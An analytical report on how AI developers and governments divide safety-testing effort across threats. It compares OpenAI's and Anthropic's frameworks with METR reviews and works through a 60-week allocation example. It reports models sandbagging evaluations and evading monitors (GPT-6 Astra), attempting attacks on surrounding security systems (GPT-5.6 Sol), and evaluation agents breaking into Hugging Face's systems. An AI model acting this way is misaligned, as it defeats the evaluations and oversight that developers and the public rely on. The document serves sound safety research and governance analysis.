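Suppose, as before, that a week of shared testing is worth half a week spent on each threat. Twenty weeks of shared tests then give each of the three threats the equivalent of 10 weeks, which is the minimum. At the mean probability of 0.0080, the next 28 weeks do the most good on loss of control. The last 12 weeks are the reserve, and they also go to loss of control unless something triggers moving them elsewhere, because a mistake there would do the most harm.

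If nothing triggers a move, the team spends 20 weeks on shared tests and 40 on loss of control. That gives cyberattacks and biological weapons the equivalent of 10 weeks each, and loss of control the equivalent of 50.

| Division of the 60 weeks | Loss left at the low probability | Loss left at the high probability |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret without shared tests | 1.60 | 5.54 |
| 20 weeks of shared tests, 40 on loss of control | 1.22 | 5.32 |

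The mixed rule does better at both ends of the range, and therefore at every probability in between. The improvement comes from the shared tests, not from combining rules. If minimax regret also allowed shared tests, it would assign about 19 weeks to them and 41 to loss of control, almost the same plan. The mixed rule's practical advantage is that people can argue about its parts separately, so a colleague who thinks the minimum is too small doesn't have to reopen the argument about probability.

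The result also depends on the shared tests being fairly good. If a shared week were worth less than about 0.46 of a week to each threat, minimax regret without shared tests would do better at the high probability. If models recognised the tests, so that a shared week was worth only a fifth of a week for loss of control, the mixed rule would leave 6.75 there instead of 5.32. A team that doubts its shared tests should do more separate work on loss of control.

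### What should move the reserve

A board chooses which problems the Pentagon's reserve fund pays for. A testing team can leave itself less discretion by naming the triggers for using its reserve before the work starts, when nobody yet knows whose project will benefit.

Suppose the shared tests show that a model can break into a realistic company network unaided, and the team raises its estimate of the probability of a cyberattack from 0.1 to 0.5. Moving the 12 reserve weeks to cyberattacks would then remove 1.37 of expected loss, compared with 0.54 at the mean probability if they stayed on loss of control. The team could therefore use "the model completes the whole network exercise without help" as the trigger for moving them.

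The team should require stronger evidence to act on good news than on bad news. Moving the reserve from loss of control to more shared tests would gain 0.31 at the low probability, lose 1.12 at the high one, and gain about 0.08 at the mean. Keeping the weeks on loss of control therefore gives up a small expected gain to avoid a larger loss if the probability is at the top of the range. A few clean test results should not be enough to change this allocation, because they are weak evidence about rare failures.

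Another trigger should be the team's loss-of-control tests missing most of the flaws it planted to check them. In that case, 12 more weeks of the same tests will do little good, and the team should use the reserve for better ones. DHS had no such check in 2005, and GAO noted that without basic standards for first responders' performance, it was difficult to tell what the grants had achieved.

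## How AI developers and governments choose what to test

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of dangers, with capability thresholds that mark when a model needs stronger safeguards. Neither publishes anything like the 60-week plan in the running example, but their lists determine much of how they divide their effort, because a developer routinely tests new models for the dangers on its list and needs a special reason to test for anything else.

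### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI meant to "go deep" in these categories and use a separate process to look for dangers outside them. This was roughly equivalent to guaranteeing each of the four a minimum amount of evaluation effort.

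OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company was still applying in September 2026, is harder to get into. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the AI to a severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
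4. Net new: nobody could cause the harm in that way, at that scale or for that cost with the tools of about 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

Three groups of capabilities meet OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. OpenAI needs strong safeguards before releasing a model that reaches the High threshold, though for self-improvement it needs only tighter security. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also needs strong safeguards during development.

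Probability hardly matters under these criteria, since a path to harm can be plausible but very unlikely. Severity is pass or fail, so a harm ten times worse than another that passes gets no extra weight. The result is close to a guaranteed minimum of testing for each risk that meets the criteria. The thresholds are capabilities-based because they describe what a model can do, although OpenAI also writes a threat model for each category.

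OpenAI also prioritises effort within the list. It runs automated tests on every covered model and sets beforehand the scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, can then ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory trial. Holding deep dives back until a score triggers them is sensible as long as the automated tests err towards false alarms. OpenAI puts biological tests ahead of chemical ones because biological weapons could do more damage, and it uses the biological results as an indicator for both. That saves effort, but a model's skill with viruses may not reliably indicate its skill with nerve agents.

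### Severe harms that are hard to measure

Under both the "measurable" criterion and probability weighting, evaluators spend no time on flaws that testing cannot find. But how hard a harm is to measure has little to do with how likely or severe it is, so the "measurable" criterion can remove some of the worst dangers from the list.

OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear and radiological capabilities in 2025. It said that building a nuclear weapon takes fissile material and specialised equipment that are very hard to get, and that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. The difficulty of getting materials and equipment is a reason to think the harm is unlikely, but the need for a classified setting is only a reason to think OpenAI is the wrong organisation to test for it.

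Most of the abilities that matter for loss of control are also not on the list. OpenAI made them "Research Categories", along with nuclear and radiological capabilities. These abilities include working for long periods without direction, surviving and spreading without human help, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for the Research Categories and to publish summaries where feasible, but it does not promise to test every release for them. The categories are therefore guaranteed a minimum amount of research, but OpenAI does not say how much.

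Even a little research of this kind can be very valuable. Suppose the team in the running example has no working test for loss of control. For the current model, it should spend 30 weeks on each of the other two threats. If it uses 10 of those 60 weeks to try to build a test, the loss remaining from the other two threats rises by 0.13. If the new test works on the next model, the best division of effort at the mean probability leaves a loss of 2.21 instead of about 8.5. A one-in-ten chance of success would therefore reduce the expected loss on the next model by about 0.63, nearly five times the increase on the current one.

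Sandbagging is a special case because it can make the tests for everything else unreliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that when researchers pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could underperform on evaluations without the monitors noticing. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions, so this is evidence of the model's ability to sandbag more than its inclination to do so. Still, if a model can hide its skill at biology, biological capability is less measurable than the list implies. OpenAI suggests finding a testing method that overcomes the sandbagging, or else assuming a conservative upper bound on the model's ability.

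A model can also become too good for the available tests. Read literally, the second criterion would drop a capability at that point, but OpenAI sensibly made harder tests. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have been trained on some of the answers, OpenAI built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws. It also had experts try the model against a well-protected browser and operating system.

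### Persuasion leaves one list and joins another

Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, a model counted as Critical for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025, saying it did not fit the criteria and citing the definition of severe harm. The company said it would instead rely on rules against political manipulation, investigations of misuse, and work with legislators and other companies.

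*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, finds this argument unpersuasive because a problem that needs a response from society may also need one from the developer.

The two sides seem to have different models in mind. The 2023 threshold described a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. Such a model might well cause thousands of deaths, whereas an ordinary influence campaign is unlikely to.

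A year later, OpenAI brought persuasion back under the name "harmful manipulation" in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) wrote the framework to meet Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for AI, and announced it on 28 May 2026. It also covers cyber offence, CBRN weapons and loss of control. Its definition of risk includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, a far lower threshold than in the Preparedness Framework.

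The legal list of four risks has changed OpenAI's paperwork more than its testing. OpenAI estimates probability and severity for three of them but not for manipulation. It says its approach to manipulation is at an early stage, and it prefers monitoring after release to testing before release. Its risk tiers for loss of control are also exploratory, except those for self-improvement.

Writing down the tiers is still somewhat useful because outsiders can compare them with results. A model reaches the second loss-of-control tier if it works at roughly the level of a human expert and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning. Astra evaded OpenAI's monitors in some sabotage tests. This falls short of reliable evasion, but the gap is small enough to be worth testing.

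### Critical cyber capabilities

OpenAI's cyber tests show that tracking a category of risk can change how a developer handles a model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its model Astra. It paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was Critical, its first model to reach that level, and two days later it released Astra with extra safeguards.

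OpenAI acted before it had proof, as the worst-case rule recommends, but only for a capability already on its list. A developer that can't rule out a danger will act if it has a threshold to compare the danger with, and most Research Categories have no threshold.

A different weakness came to light after an accident that summer, in which AI agents running a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was internal use of its best models and its largest training runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI does not say that this gap allowed the break-in, but it has since extended monitoring to all training and evaluation with tools for models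 at or above a certain level.

The accident also made threat models harder to separate. OpenAI now assesses whether severe cyber harm could come from a malicious user or from a model acting without authorisation, so one set of cyber tests serves both. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already noted that cybersecurity was the only tracked category that triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Much of the guaranteed attention to loss of control therefore comes through the cyber category.

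OpenAI then based a new test on the accident, giving models very hard tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. This is encouraging, but Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or just taught it to do well on alignment tests.

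OpenAI said in August that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* arranged safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to public release. This could become another way to divide testing, by where a model is used instead of by what it might do.

### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) has four thresholds. The first covers AI that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, and the second covers AI that could replace the rare experts able to design new ones. The third covers misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the fourth covers AI that automates research in important fields.

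Anthropic chooses what to test largely by severity, reserving "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats. It also considers ease of measurement. Its research threshold mentions energy, robotics and weapons development, but Anthropic tests only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess. Its better reason is that faster AI research could quickly bring on all the other dangers, which is an argument for a test shared across threat models.

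| Danger | OpenAI's 2025 framework | OpenAI's 2026 legal framework | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Risk tiers | Two thresholds |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | Listed, threat models still in development | No threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Risk tiers | No threshold |
| Automated AI research | Tracked | Part of loss of control | Threshold |
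| Loss of control | Mostly research | Mostly exploratory tiers | Threshold |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Outside the framework | Exploratory | No threshold |

The two companies differ most on cyberattacks and loss of control. Anthropic's policy names no level of cyber skill at which the company must act, though Anthropic may still run cyber tests.

OpenAI and Anthropic also respond differently when a risk is hard to measure. OpenAI's criterion limits its main list to risks it can test, while Anthropic keeps the hard cases and accepts weaker evidence about them. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it wanted. It kept the threat model and began writing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models. Its current policy goes further. Anthropic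 says it cannot specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it asks for a strong argument that the risk is low.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and must explain in it how it chose its threat models. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has more than 60 pages on misalignment, including about two defending the claim that its threat modelling is sufficient. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent blog post, notes that the misalignment rating rose from "very low" to "low". The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but with less confidence, because models had reached the top of the best task-based tests.

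These ratings are of limited use for dividing effort, because two threats can both be rated "low" even though one is a hundred times as likely as the other.

### What METR's reviews imply for testing

Outside reviewers have checked parts of these reports. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

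The review of misalignment is the most useful for planning. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also agreed that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

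METR's review was fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. After reading material missing from the public version, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

A safety argument based on a model's limited ability holds only while those limits remain. Suppose the team in the running example puts the probability of loss of control at 0.0001 while the limits hold and 0.05 once they are gone. A one-in-ten chance that the next model will exceed them has the same effect as one dissenting expert in ten, and shifts about 42 weeks of evaluation effort to loss of control.

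By the same argument, the team should use those weeks to repeat its tests of covert ability on every new model, since everything else depends on them. It should also start work on tests of behaviour and monitoring before it needs them, perhaps by planting violations to see whether the monitors detect them. If it waits until a model is capable enough to be dangerous, it will have to rely on tests that nobody has checked.

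### Scenarios, legal lists and public testers

In its 2025 Frontier AI Framework, Meta started by naming catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons. It then wrote threat scenarios that could lead to them and asked whether a model would uniquely enable one of those scenarios. This is close to threat-based planning. OpenAI acknowledges that its five criteria drew partly on Meta's. Meta had no equivalent of OpenAI's "measurable" criterion but still left out loss of control, so that criterion cannot be the only reason developers neglect this risk.

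The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, limits developers' choice of what to test. Companies that sign it must assess CBRN weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and must also look for other large-scale risks. They then estimate each risk's probability and severity, which is something like probability weighting. The four named risks are guaranteed some attention, but OpenAI's treatment of manipulation shows how little that can be.

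Governments also run their own tests. The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 research agenda lists cyber misuse, chemical and biological misuse, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. This list is broader than either company's list of thresholds. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a narrower task. When the Commerce Department set it up under that name in June 2025, it told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to examine foreign AI systems. Focusing on "demonstrable" risks has much the same effect as focusing on "measurable" ones, because loss of control is the hardest of these dangers to demonstrate in advance.

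An independent group can focus on a single threat. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined only the danger from misaligned AI agents working inside AI developers, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The report complements the companies' lists because it covers a danger they find hard to measure and applies the same approach to all four.

### How the frameworks score

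*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

The median score for identifying risks was 16%. Most developers scored close to zero for looking for unknown risks, because they concentrate on fixed categories such as CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. Every developer scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Without such a limit, a developer has no clear way to decide when it has tested one threat enough to move on to another.

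The scores should be read with some caution because Stelling and colleagues judged written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, and used criteria that follow an earlier proposal by some of the same people. A framework built on guaranteed minimums would lose marks for not stating a probability, even if its developer had good reason to distrust such an estimate. The study also predates Anthropic's rewritten policy and OpenAI's legal framework. But the finding about unknown risks does not depend much on the scoring system, and it describes a real change at OpenAI, whose 2023 framework had a separate part on searching for such risks.

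Stelling and colleagues add that California can fine developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks. The possible fines give developers a reason to keep their promises, but also to word them vaguely.

### Staff, money and hours

OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks contain no figures for the staff, money or test hours assigned to each threat. Anthropic makes one senior employee responsible for allocating "sufficient resources" but does not define "sufficient". The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI denies disbanding it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

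The available figures do not show how much testing effort goes to each threat. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the models it monitors, but this monitoring is a safeguard rather than a test. The UK institute put its funding at about £66 million a year in 2025 but did not break it down by threat. The testing periods that METR and SecureBio have disclosed show how long a group had a model, but not how many people worked on it.

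An auditor therefore could not compare a stated requirement for AI testing with the people available to meet it, as GAO did for the Army. If developers published the staff-weeks they spend on each threat model, readers could see whether a developer that lists loss of control spends 40 weeks on it or two. Publishing these figures would reveal little that could help an attacker.
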